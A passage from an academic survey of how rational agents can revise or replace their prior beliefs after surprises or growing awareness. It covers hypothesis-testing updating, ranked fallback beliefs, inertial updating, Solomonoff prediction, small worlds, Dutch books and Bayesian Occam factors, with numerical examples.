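Schipper suggests that ordinary reverse Bayesianism suits routine discoveries, while his generalised rule suits transformative ones that lead an agent to reconsider its prior. Yet nothing in the example makes the second proposition transformative. The switch happens because the agent acts on one prior and ignores the other. If it weighted the two priors by its confidence in each, it would give the first proposition a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after its awareness grew.

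## Replacing the model after a surprise

Pettigrew thinks an agent can reasonably stop relying on its old prior, but he gives no rule for when it should do so or what it should believe afterwards. Several economists have proposed such rules. In most of their theories, the agent chooses another prior when it observes something that its old prior made improbable or impossible, not when it has a new idea.

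Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, uses coin tosses to explain why conditionalization may not be enough. An agent that is certain a coin is fair must still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss after 100 heads in a row. It could avoid this by starting with some probability on every possible bias. But if the coin then alternates between heads and tails, this agent becomes ever more confident that the tosses are independent and the coin is fair, because half of them have come up heads. It could add alternation to its prior too, but it would always leave out some other pattern. Weinstein compares an agent that must allow for every pattern in advance to a chess player who must choose an entire strategy before the first move.

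### Testing a prior against the news

The agent in Ortoleva's *hypothesis-testing* theory has a threshold, a list of candidate priors, and a *prior over priors*, which weights each candidate by how plausible the agent finds it. Before any news arrives, the agent picks the candidate with the greatest weight and bases all its decisions on it.

When it learns that an event *A* has happened, the agent checks what probability its current prior gave to *A*. If this is above the threshold, the agent conditionalizes as usual. If it is at or below the threshold, the agent rejects the prior and goes back to the full list. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to *A*, and picks the candidate with the highest product:

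$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\rho(\pi)\,\pi(A)$$

Here ρ(π) is the weight of the candidate π. The agent then conditionalizes the winner on *A*. The rejected prior is still on the list, so it can win again.

Ortoleva's example is an investor who relies on an economic model until a financial crisis makes her doubt it. Suppose she has two candidate models: a calm one, in which the probability of a crisis in any year is 2 per cent, and a fragile one, in which it is 30 per cent. In both, a crisis in one year doesn't affect the chance of a crisis in the next. Her threshold is 5 per cent. The table shows her response to a crisis under two sets of starting weights, and compares her with an investor who averages the two models' forecasts according to their weights.

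| | Calm 0.80, fragile 0.20 | Calm 0.95, fragile 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: weight × probability of crisis | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Fragile: weight × probability of crisis | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| Weights after the crisis (calm, fragile) | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| Model she uses after the crisis | Fragile | Calm |
| Her forecast of a crisis in the coming year, before and after | 2%, then 30% | 2%, then 2% |
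| The averaging investor's forecast, before and after | 7.6%, then 24% | 3.4%, then 14% |

She starts with the calm model and rejects it after the crisis because it gave the crisis only a 2 per cent chance. She then switches to the fragile model if her starting weight on the calm model was below 0.9375 (0.8, for example), but reconsiders and picks the calm model again if it was higher (0.95, for example). A second crisis the following year would move her to the fragile model even with a starting weight of 0.95.

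The threshold can also stop her from switching when the evidence favours the other model. If the calm model had given a crisis a probability of 6 per cent, the products in the first column would be 0.048 for the calm model and 0.060 for the fragile model, so the fragile model would be more plausible. But 6 per cent is above her threshold, so she would keep the calm model without looking at the list.

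The averaging investor applies Bayes' rule to a single prior, the weighted mixture of the two models, so her forecasts move more smoothly. Compared with her, Ortoleva's investor overreacts to the crisis in the first case and ignores it in the second. Ortoleva accepts that a standard Bayesian would average, but gives four reasons why people might use one model instead: examining models takes effort, people tend to disregard small probabilities, they like simplicity, and complicated combinations of theories can fit past data too closely and forecast badly. That effort explains why an investor might start with only one model, but it explains less well why she would again keep only one after a crisis has led her to compare both.

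He also extends the theory to a cautious agent that has a set of priors and judges each option by whichever prior makes it look worst. This agent replaces the whole set if the news had a probability at or below the threshold under even one of those priors. Adding a prior to the set can therefore only make the agent quicker to abandon it.

### Dynamic consistency and dynamic coherence

An investor who changes models may regret plans she made under the old one. Suppose that before the crisis, a client offers her £10 for a contract that takes effect only if there is a crisis this year, and then obliges her to pay £100 if there is another next year. Under the calm model, she expects the contract to cost her £2 on average if it takes effect, so she agrees. After the crisis she uses the fragile model, expects the contract to cost her £30, and would pay to get out of it. She has violated *dynamic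 consistency*, which requires choices made after news arrives to match the plans made for it beforehand.

Dynamic consistency is the usual justification for Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility before and after the news, believes the news, and doesn't change its ranking of gambles with known odds because of it. If the agent is also dynamically consistent, it must conditionalize on any news to which it gave a positive probability. Dynamic consistency imposes no requirement after a null event, which is an event the agent gave zero probability.

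Ortoleva keeps the other assumptions and replaces dynamic consistency with *dynamic coherence*, which forbids circular reactions to news. Suppose somebody draws a ball and tells the agent that it is one of two colours. On hearing "red or blue", the agent becomes certain that the ball is blue. On hearing "blue or green", it becomes certain of green, and on hearing "green or red", certain of red. Each reaction might be reasonable by itself, but together they form a loop, because the first report makes the agent certain that the second is true, the second makes it certain of the third, and the third makes it certain of the first. Dynamic coherence requires an agent to have the same beliefs after every report in such a loop, but this agent's beliefs differ after each one. An agent that gave all three colours a positive probability and conditionalized could not form this loop, because it would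 still give red some probability after hearing "red or blue".

Dynamic coherence permits the investor's change of mind about the contract, which dynamic consistency forbids. But it also restricts reactions to null events, which dynamic consistency does not, so it is not simply a weaker condition. Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies the standard assumptions and dynamic coherence exactly when it behaves as if it were testing its prior as described above. The threshold can be zero exactly when the agent also satisfies dynamic consistency. Such an agent conditionalizes after any non-null event and looks for a new prior only after a null event.

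The formal theory evaluates everything the agent has learned using the original weights. Suppose the investor who started with a weight of 0.8 on the calm model has switched to the fragile model, and four quiet years follow. Over all five years, the calm model's product is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or about 0.0148, and the fragile model's is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.0144, so she returns to the calm model. If she had tested only the model in use against each new year, with the same 5 per cent threshold, she would have kept the fragile model for ever, because under that model a quiet year has a probability of 70 per cent and a crisis 30 per cent, both above the threshold.

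Luo and Qian (2022), in *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating*, prove that the order in which compatible pieces of information arrive does not affect the agent's final belief. To describe the same agent one step at a time, they give it a separate threshold for each thing it may already have learned. For the investor to reject the fragile model when she should, her threshold before the fourth quiet year has to be at least 70 per cent, which makes "surprise" a misleading word for what changes her mind.

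### How little the axioms rule out

Weinstein objects that dynamic coherence puts almost no restriction on the new belief. The axiom applies only to loops in which each piece of news makes the agent certain of the next. If the agent always gives positive probability to every state compatible with the news, then hearing *A* makes it certain of *B* only if every state in *A* is also in *B*. All the events in such a loop must then be the same event, so the axiom rules nothing out.

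The theory allows extreme changes of belief that look irrational. Suppose an agent thinks a ball is red with probability 98 per cent, blue with 1 per cent and green with 1 per cent. It then learns that the ball is not green, which it had considered 99 per cent likely, and concludes that the ball is blue with probability 99 per cent. This can happen if the threshold is 0.99 and the agent had given its original prior a weight of 0.502 and a second prior, with blue at 99 per cent and red at 1 per cent, a weight of 0.498. Because the probability of the news was not above the threshold, the agent compares the priors again, multiplying each one's weight by the probability it gave to the news. The result is 0.502 × 0.99, or about 0.497, for the original prior and 0.498 × 1 for the second, so the agent adopts the second prior. The only firm limit on the threshold is that it must be below 1, so an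 agent can't reject its prior after news it was certain would come.

Ortoleva partly solves this problem by requiring that there always be a single best candidate. Without that condition, he explains, the theory would fit any agent that maximises expected utility, because a theorist could give every conceivable prior the same weight and let the agent choose among the ties. But as the example shows, candidates that nearly tie leave almost as much freedom.

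The theory makes definite predictions once someone fixes the candidates, their weights and the threshold in advance, as with the calm and fragile models. The axioms don't specify these, and an observer can't fully recover them from an agent's choices because, as Ortoleva notes, different weights and even different lists of candidates can produce the same behaviour.

Weinstein adds that a low threshold doesn't guarantee that rejections are rare. Suppose an agent believes a coin is fair and watches five tosses. Every sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 1/32, or about 3 per cent, so with a threshold of 5 per cent the agent rejects its prior whatever happens. If it learned only that there were three heads, which has a probability of 31 per cent, it would keep the prior. Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests on one set of data. An agent needs to decide beforehand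 which outcomes would count against its model, and check that their combined probability is small.

### A ranked list of fallback beliefs

The agent that trusted the urn's label gave green probability zero, so it couldn't use Bayes' rule to update when a green ball appeared. A player in a game can face the same problem when an opponent makes a move that the player's theory of the game ruled out. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson suggested in 1982 that the player should then try their second most likely hypothesis, then the third if that one also rules out the move, and so on. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) developed this suggestion into a full theory of updating in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*.

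Their example is a coin toss. The agent begins certain that the coin will land on heads or tails, with probability 1/2 each. Its first fallback belief is that the coin lands on its edge, with probability 7/8 for one part of the edge and 1/8 for a part that has worn thin. Its second is that the coin lands on one of two marked locations, with probability 1/2 each. After a surprise, the agent takes the first belief on this list that gives the news a positive probability and conditionalizes it on the news.

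If the agent hears that the coin showed neither heads nor tails, it adopts the edge belief and gives the marked locations probability zero. If it then hears that the coin isn't resting on the thicker part of the edge either, it becomes certain that the coin is on the thin part.

A hypothesis tester with the same three beliefs can respond differently. Suppose the beliefs have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the threshold is zero. After the first report, the edge belief has the largest product of weight and likelihood, 1/3 against 1/6 for the marked locations. After the second, its product falls to 1/3 × 1/8, or 1/24, so the agent switches to the marked locations, which are still at 1/6. It now accepts a possibility it had given probability zero one report earlier. This may be reasonable, because a coin on its edge was unlikely to be on the thin part, which makes the second report evidence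 against the edge belief. An agent that averaged the two beliefs would also have come to favour the marked locations.

The axiom that separates the two theories extends dynamic consistency to beliefs the agent adopts after a surprise. After the coin fails to show a face, the agent must stick to the plans it then makes for responding to further news. Luo and Qian use much the same axiom and show that it implies dynamic coherence. Dominiak and colleagues prove that ranked lists describe exactly the conditional probability systems that Halpern and colleagues use. Dominiak and colleagues also prove that an agent with a ranked list is a special kind of hypothesis tester, with a threshold of zero and weights that fall steeply from one belief to the next. In the coin example, the edge belief would need more than eight times the weight of the belief in the marked locations.

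They also propose a version with a positive threshold, in which the agent stops at the first belief that assigned the news a probability above that threshold. Only the ranking of beliefs matters, so after a crisis the investor would switch from the calm model to the fragile one whether her starting weight on the calm model was 0.8 or 0.95. She could not reject the calm model and immediately choose it again.

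### Paradigm change as the smallest change

An agent might instead choose the new belief that differs least from its old one. In *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023), the agent considers every set of probabilities that makes the news certain and picks the one closest to its prior. This always gives an answer, even after a null event, because the distance from the prior to any other set of probabilities is well defined.

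The answer depends on how the agent measures distance. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.60 to the ball being red, 0.35 to blue and 0.05 to green, then learns that the ball is not red.

| Measure of distance | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| One that preserves the old ratios, as Bayes' rule does | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Ordinary straight-line distance | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| One that favours green because the agent would like it to be green | 0.25 | 0.75 |

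The first measure belongs to a family related to *relative entropy*, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. The second splits red's 0.60 equally between blue and green. Under the third, the agent behaves as if it had added weight to green before conditionalizing, and Dominiak and colleagues use it to represent wishful thinking. They call all three "distances", but they require only that no other belief is as close to the prior as the prior itself.

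They prove that minimising such a distance follows from the same axioms as Ortoleva's theory, including dynamic coherence. Any agent that tests and replaces its prior also behaves as if it were making the smallest possible change, by some measure of distance, and vice versa. The investor who goes from the calm model to the fragile one can therefore be described as making either a revolutionary change or the smallest possible one. The theorem gives only weak support for making the smallest change, because the axioms don't determine how to measure distance. To recommend caution, a theorist would have to argue for a particular measure.

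The two approaches are easier to tell apart when the news is a statement about probabilities, such as "the chance of a crisis is 30 per cent". Such a statement excludes no state, so an agent can't conditionalize on it in the usual way. Vandenburgh (2020), in *Learning as Hypothesis Testing*, proposes that an agent whose theory conflicts with the statement adopts the theory that is most likely under its prior over priors, among those that agree with the statement. The investor would switch to the fragile model and accept its other implications, such as which banks are safe.

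In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) instead have the agent move to the nearest belief that satisfies the statement, and they use different axioms for this wider kind of information. Suppose a doctor thinks a treatment has a 0.5 probability of doing nothing, 0.3 of bringing partial improvement and 0.2 of bringing complete improvement. An AI-assisted assessment then reports that 80 per cent of similar patients improved. If her measure of distance extends Bayes' rule, she raises partial improvement to 0.48 and complete improvement to 0.32, keeping their ratio at three to two. Several measures of distance have this property, but they can give different results for other statements, such as "complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial improvement". Two doctors with the same prior and the same information can therefore reach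 different conclusions, even though both count as Bayesian in this extended sense.

The state space stays fixed in all these theories. It includes the crisis, the worn edge of the coin or the failed treatment from the start, even if the agent gives that possibility probability zero. The agent that trusted the urn's label can therefore use a fallback belief in which some balls are green, but the agent that lacks the concept of green can't, because none of its candidate priors allows for a green ball.

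### When the agent's own actions produce the evidence

Halpern and colleagues study an agent whose actions affect what it observes, whereas agents in the theories above receive information passively. Acting on a false model can therefore lead the agent to the evidence that refutes the model or keep the agent away from that evidence. In their theory, a *causal model* is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others. The agent acts by setting some variables and observing others, and it considers both the immediate benefit and what it might learn for later.

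They give a numerical version of the story of the governor who paid a bounty for dead cobras. In the true model, a bounty leads people both to hunt snakes and to breed them. The snake population equals 1, minus 1 if people hunt, plus 2 if they breed. The governor loses 2 for each unit of snakes and 1 if he pays the bounty. His model is the same except that it leaves out breeding.

| | Snakes | Utility |
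|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty, in the governor's model | 0 | −1 |
| Bounty, in the true model | 2 | −5 |

The governor offers the bounty because he expects −1 instead of −2, but he gets −5. His model can't explain such a large loss, so he learns at once that it is false. He turns to a belief he held in reserve and withdraws the bounty. He is then in a *steady state*: his action is the best one according to his beliefs, and his observations give him no reason to change them. He recovers easily because Halpern and colleagues made his reserve belief the true model. If his reserve belief had been that hunters had missed some nests, he might have raised the bounty.

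Their second example is a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They value performing the ritual at 9 and skipping it at 0. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts. If they skipped the ritual once, the sun would rise anyway and their model would fail, but they believe they would only lose a day of sunlight. They care about learning things that could improve later decisions, but they see nothing to learn here because they are certain their model is right. This is also a steady state that can last forever.

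If outcomes don't depend on chance, and the agent's current and reserve beliefs cover the true model, the agent eventually reaches a steady state, because each change of belief permanently rules out at least one of finitely many models. The agent may still settle on a false model, as the example of the tribe shows.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent may never settle on one model. In the third example, it repeatedly chooses between right and left, each of which actually succeeds half the time. It considers two models. In the right-hand model, right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and in the left-hand model these figures are reversed. While the agent chooses right, each success multiplies the odds on the right-hand model by 1.5 and each failure halves them, so one success and one failure together cut the odds by a quarter. The agent eventually comes to believe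 the left-hand model and switches to left. But left also succeeds only half the time, which counts against the left-hand model, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats for ever.

The agent in this example never changes its paradigm. Both models allow for success and failure on either side, so nothing it sees is inexplicable, and it conditionalizes correctly throughout. But neither model is true, and the agent has no reason to consult its reserve. It could discover that both models are false by recording its results on each side separately. After a few hundred attempts on each side, a success rate near 50 per cent on the right would be very improbable under one model, and the same rate on the left would be very improbable under the other.

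Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete but can't say what is missing. It gives each action *a* a probability ξ(*a*) of producing something inexplicable. The value it places on such an unforeseeable discovery is a single number, *v*\*:

$$\text{value of } a=\xi(a)\,v^{*}+\big(1-\xi(a)\big)\times\big(\text{value of } a \text{ under its current models}\big)$$

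Suppose the tribe's members value each day at 90 per cent of the day before. Performing the ritual for ever is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9), or 90, and skipping it once and then resuming it is worth 81. If they think skipping it has a 10 per cent chance of revealing something they can't foresee, and performing it has none, they will skip it only if 0.1 × *v*\* + 0.9 × 81 exceeds 90. So *v*\* must be above 171, nearly twice what they expect from the rest of their lives under the ritual. Halpern and colleagues conclude more generally that the unknown is attractive mainly when the familiar options are poor. The formula doesn't help the tribe's members choose *v*\*, though, and they have little to base it on if they have never been surprised before.

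### Changing the prior as awareness grows

Schipper's 2025 theory, unlike the others, does not fix the state space, because it combines Ortoleva's choice among priors with reverse Bayesianism. As the previous section described, his agent can abandon a prior in which it was 90 per cent confident, because it divides that confidence among many extensions of the prior and then uses whichever extension of any prior has the greatest weight.

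In the urn example, suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to a prior in which red and blue are equally likely, and 0.1 to a rival prior in which red has probability 2/3 and blue 1/3. It then notices for the first time that balls can be smooth or notched, so each colour splits in two. Schipper considers ten extensions of the first prior, numbered *n* = 1 to 10, which give a smooth ball of each colour a probability of 1/(2*n*). The table shows three of them and the rival's only extension.

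| Extension | Weight | Red, notched | Red, smooth | Blue, notched | Blue, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior, *n* = 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First prior, *n* = 2 | 0.09 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First prior, *n* = 10 | 0.09 | 9/20 | 1/20 | 9/20 | 1/20 |
| Rival | 0.10 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Every extension of the first prior still gives red a total of 1/2, and the rival's extension gives red 3/6 + 1/6, or 2/3. The rival's extension has more weight than any other extension, so the agent now thinks red is twice as likely as blue.

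Unlike Ortoleva's rule, this one applies when the agent realises that balls might have notches, even if it hasn't observed a notched ball. The rule doesn't use the threshold, because the agent had never given "notched" a probability to compare with it. The agent therefore chooses again every time its awareness grows. It chooses from a new list of extensions, whereas Ortoleva's agent always returns to its original list.

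The agent in this example changes its mind because it is less sure how to extend the first prior than how to extend the rival. That is a poor reason to think red balls are more common. Ortoleva's rule has the same weakness even without new concepts. If the investor split her calm model into five versions, with crisis probabilities from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent and a weight of 0.16 each, the fragile model would have the largest weight, at 0.2. She would use it even before any crisis, although she gave a total weight of 0.8 to the view that crises are rare.

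Schipper's agent could avoid this by first choosing between the two old priors and then choosing among the extensions of the one it picked. It would keep the probability of red at 1/2, but noticing notches would never be enough to make it change its prior. For a new idea to count against an old prior, the agent would need to judge how well each prior fits with that idea, and the rule leaves that judgement to the agent.

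## What new models cost, and when the cost is worth paying

An agent that explains a surprise as an error keeps its old model and every plan it made with it. An agent that adds states or adopts a new prior has more work to do. It may also break commitments it made under the old model, or build a model that fits the surprise only by accident. An agent could avoid these problems by starting with a model that covers everything, but such a model would require more resources than any agent has.

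### Covering every pattern in advance

Weinstein's agent failed to recognise an alternating coin because it had left that pattern out of its prior. Including the pattern would have taken very little probability away from the agent's other hypotheses. If the agent had given a one-in-a-million chance to "heads, tails, heads, tails, repeating forever" and the rest to a fair coin, it would have thought the two about equally likely after 20 tosses that fit the pattern, because each such toss doubles the pattern's odds against the fair coin.

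There are too many patterns to think of in advance. A hundred coin tosses can come out in about 10<sup>30</sup> ways. Weinstein points out that even if only a tiny fraction of these would make the agent want a new model, that can still be an enormous number of sequences. If the fraction were one in a billion, the agent would have to think of about 10<sup>21</sup> sequences before the first toss.

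In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program can produce. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains it roughly as the chance of producing a sequence *x* by feeding random bits to a computer that can run any program:

$$P(x)=\sum_{\rho}2^{-\ell(\rho)}$$

The sum is over the programs ρ that make the computer print a sequence beginning with *x*, excluding any that only add bits to a shorter program that does the same. The length of ρ in bits is ℓ(ρ), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. A short program can print "heads, tails" for ever, but a hundred tosses with no pattern usually need a program about as long as the sequence itself. The prior therefore favours simple patterns without ruling out any computable one.

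Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the computable processes include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". If they are right, an agent whose prior covers all computable processes would never need another model. But no agent can calculate this prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, based on an argument by Hilary Putnam, that every predictor a computer can run will fail to learn some computable pattern. For any such predictor, a second program can run it at each step and then print whichever of two outcomes the predictor gave the lower probability. This sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the next outcome a probability above 1/2.

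A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities, but Sterkenburg shows that this doesn't remove the difficulty. The approximations to a forecast eventually settle on the right value, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one, so the agent must decide when to stop calculating. If it decides by a computable rule, it becomes a computable predictor and will miss some pattern. Neth adds that agents using different programming languages may disagree about which pattern is simpler, because the length of a program depends on the language. In a sufficiently odd language, "ten zeros, then ones for ever" is simpler than "zeros for ever". Defenders reply that the priors from different languages converge as data accumulate, but Neth shows that computable approximations to them don't always converge, so the reply doesn't help agents that have to use approximations.

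### Working in small worlds

The usual alternative is to leave most possibilities out on purpose. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, associates complete foresight with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, this means choosing one detailed policy for the rest of your life, allowing for everything that might happen. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", and adds that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess this way. They do better to leave most problems until they arise, which means confining each decision to a *small world*, a simplified problem in which they can examine every possibility.

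To show how states multiply, Savage describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. The egg is good or rotten, so there are two states. If the cook also isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, there are four. Each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, so adding ten instead of one would give 2,048.

A small world also treats uncertain outcomes as definite. Jones, for example, is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a saloon car or a convertible, or keep the money. He can treat the convertible as a definite prize, although its value to him depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he may wish he had kept the money. Savage doubts that anyone can state general principles for choosing small worlds, and leaves the choice to judgement and experience.

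Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that the case for Bayes' rule depends on this restriction. In his reading, Savage expected people to ask what they would believe after each possible piece of news, and to revise their opinions until the answers were consistent. Someone who has done this has already thought through the news before it arrives, so they have no reason to depart from Bayes' rule. But in a large world people can't examine everything, so they should give most thought to the events they consider likely. If an event they neglected then happens, Binmore thinks they would be foolish not to reconsider, even if they break Bayes' rule by doing so. Huttegger (2017), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, applies the same distinction to learning and discusses learning procedures that allow for new concepts.

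Binmore also questions how much consistency matters. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. To weigh accuracy against consistency, an agent needs to know what harm an inconsistency can do.

### The price of inconsistency

Weinstein measures that cost in money. He considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every sequence it might still observe and accepts any bet it doesn't expect to lose money on. He proves that such an agent always updates by Bayes' rule if and only if nobody can make a *Dutch book* against it, a set of bets that it accepts when offered but that together guarantee a loss. Both conditions are equivalent to dynamic consistency.

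Suppose an agent believes that a coin is fair, but will switch to a 90 per cent chance of heads if the first five tosses are all heads. It gives that run a probability of 1/32. A bookmaker can exploit the switch with three bets:

| Bet | If the first five tosses are heads | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss, the agent agrees to sell a ticket for $50 after five heads. The ticket pays $100 if the sixth toss is heads. | Receives $50 | $0 |
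| After five heads, the agent buys the ticket back. | Pays $90 | $0 |
| Before the first toss, the agent also takes a side bet on five heads. | Wins $38.75 | Loses $1.25 |
| Total | Loses $1.25 | Loses $1.25 |

The agent considers every bet fair when accepting it. The change of mind costs it $40 in one case out of 32. The side bet spreads this loss over all the cases, so the agent is certain to lose $40/32, or $1.25.

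Weinstein proves that the guaranteed loss can't exceed the prior probability of a shift multiplied by the most the agent can lose on bets it makes after one. If the agent expects to change models 5 per cent of the time, and can commit to losing at most $100 after a change, no Dutch book can guarantee a loss of more than $5. This is because, under the agent's original prior, the bets it accepts before any shift have an expected value of at least zero. Those it accepts afterwards can lose at most $100, and only in cases with a total probability of 5 per cent, so the expected loss on all the bets is at most $5. The guaranteed loss is the least the agent can lose in any case, so it can't exceed the expected loss.

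By the same reasoning, an agent that changes its prior only after null events can't suffer a guaranteed loss, because it assigns probability zero to such a change. The calculation doesn't cover events the agent hasn't thought of, since Weinstein's agent can list all the outcomes from the start.

A Dutch book also requires the agent to make a bet before a shift that depends on what happens after it, such as the ticket on the sixth toss or the investor's contract to pay out if a second crisis followed the first. Weinstein shows that an agent that avoids such bets makes the same decisions as a Bayesian with a more complicated prior. In the coin example, this Bayesian would have believed from the start that, after five heads, the next toss would have a 90 per cent chance of heads. The agent can therefore make the same choices as a Bayesian who foresaw all its later models, without listing those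 models itself.

The $5 limit applies only to guaranteed losses. If the new model is bad, the agent may still lose the whole $100, just as a Bayesian can lose heavily by betting on a bad prior. Weinstein worries more about these larger losses, and wants agents to feel free to improve their beliefs without striving for perfect consistency.

### Planning rejections in advance

The 5 per cent in Weinstein's bound is the total probability of all the outcomes that would make the agent change models. If every sequence of tosses surprises the agent, as in the earlier example of five tosses, this total is 100 per cent and the bound rises from $5 to the full $100.

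An agent that doesn't know in advance which patterns it will notice has trouble keeping the total probability of a shift low. Weinstein's solution is a *rejection plan*. When the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it decides which future observations would make it give up its current model, and calculates how probable they are under that model. It can do this several times, as long as these probabilities never add up to more than a fixed limit along any sequence of observations. Weinstein proves that the total probability of a shift then stays within the same limit.

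Suppose the agent believes a coin is fair and allows itself a 5 per cent chance in total of wrongly rejecting that model. After HTHTHT it suspects alternation, and decides to reject the fair coin if the next seven tosses continue the pattern. A fair coin would do this with probability 1/128, or 0.8 per cent. The pattern breaks, so the agent keeps its model. Later it suspects a bias towards heads and plans to reject the fair coin if the next five tosses are all heads, which has a probability of 3.1 per cent for a fair coin. If they aren't, the agent has 1.1 per cent left, so any third pattern would have to predict at least seven tosses correctly. The agent only has to keep track of the plans it makes, and doesn't need to know what it would have suspected if the coin had landed differently.

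This test excludes the six tosses that first suggested alternation. Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking agent similarly gives a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. Both methods protect against patterns read into past data, but they make the agent slower to adopt a good model.

### Why richer models need stronger evidence

A model with more adjustable parts can fit more observations, including accidental ones. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) shows that Bayes' rule penalises this flexibility even if the agent has no prior preference for simple models. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it gives each of them less.

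In one model a coin is fair; in another its probability of heads is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The second model gives every number of heads in ten tosses, from zero to ten, the same probability of 1/11.

| Heads in ten tosses | Probability if the coin is fair | Probability if the bias is unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | Favours fair by 2.7 to 1 |
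| 7 | 0.117 | 0.091 | Favours fair by 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | Favours unknown bias by 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | Favours unknown bias by 93 to 1 |

A coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads would produce seven heads with probability 0.267, more than twice the figure for a fair coin. But the richer model also allowed for every other bias, and most of those fit badly, which lowers its overall probability. MacKay describes this overall probability as the best fit multiplied by an *Occam factor*, which is below 1 and measures how much of the model's range remains plausible given the data. Here the factor is about 0.34, and 0.267 × 0.34 gives 0.091.

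The penalty grows quickly with the number of adjustable parts. Another of MacKay's examples compares two rules that fit the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One is "add 4 each time", and the other is a cubic formula whose next two numbers are −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay lets the simple rule start anywhere from −50 to 50 and add any whole number in that range. The cubic rule has the same choice of starting points and three fractions to set. The observed sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the simple rule and 2.5 in a trillion under the cubic one, a ratio of about forty million to one.

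An agent can evade the penalty by choosing the range to fit data it has already seen. If the richer coin model had allowed only biases between 0.6 and 0.8, seven heads would have favoured it by 2.1 to 1. That result would be fair only if the agent had not used the seven heads to choose the range.

The statistician Andrew Gelman is less worried about large models. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he replies to MacKay that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model. His main obstacle is that bigger models need more elaborate priors, which are hard to construct. This is compatible with the arithmetic in the table, because an agent with both coin models doesn't have to choose between them. MacKay says that ideal Bayesian predictions average over all the models. If the two started out equally probable, the average forecast of heads on the next toss would be 57 per cent after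 seven heads and 91 per cent after ten. The agent therefore loses little accuracy by adding the richer model, but it has to think of that model first, and MacKay notes that Bayes' rule provides no method for inventing models.

### A built-in price for new categories

Statisticians who sort observations into groups face the same choice as the agent at the urn. An odd observation may be an unusual member of an old group or the first member of a new one. One standard prior for this problem is the *Chinese restaurant process*, which imagines customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables. After *n* customers have sat down, the next one joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes a new table with probability

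$$\frac{a}{n+a}$$

where *a* is a positive number that the statistician chooses. The tables represent categories, so *a* sets the price of a new category, and the price rises as observations accumulate.

In the urn example, let *a* be 1 and let each colour be a category. The probability that the next ball has a new colour is then 1/10 after 9 draws and 1/100 after 99. Suppose balls of the old colours look green 0.73 per cent of the time, as before, and a ball of a new colour looks green 10 per cent of the time, since it could be almost any colour. A green-looking ball on the tenth draw then has a 60 per cent chance of being a new colour, but on the hundredth draw the chance is only 12 per cent, so it is more likely to be an old colour misread.

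The process is consistent with reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the first 99 balls were 66 red and 33 blue, so the next is red with probability 0.66, blue with 0.33 and something new with 0.01. If the agent accepts that the hundredth ball is green, the probabilities become 66/101 for red, 33/101 for blue, 1/101 for green and 1/101 for a further new colour. Red is still twice as probable as blue, and the process also gives the probability of green, which Karni and Vierø's theorem leaves open. But the agent still has to choose *a*. With *a* at 10, the probability of a new colour after 99 draws would be about 9 per cent.

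The chance of a new category in this model also doesn't depend on how many categories have already appeared. After 99 draws, the chance of another new colour is 1 per cent whether the agent has seen two colours or fifty. Most people who had seen fifty would expect more. The Pitman–Yor process generalises the model by adding a second adjustable number, which makes a new category more likely the more categories there already are. In both models, the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability, so neither would help an agent notice that a coin was alternating between heads and tails.

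### The work of building a model

New models also take time and effort. Suppose the agent at the urn has planned a response to every possible sequence of ten draws. With two colours there are 1,024 sequences, and with three there are 59,049. If the agent assumes that order doesn't matter, it needs to consider only how many balls of each colour it has drawn, which leaves 11 cases with two colours and 66 with three. But the same assumption kept Weinstein's agent from recognising alternation.

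If the agent adds green and follows reverse Bayesianism, it has to reconsider only the choices in which green makes a difference. It may have to recheck every decision if it replaces its prior instead.

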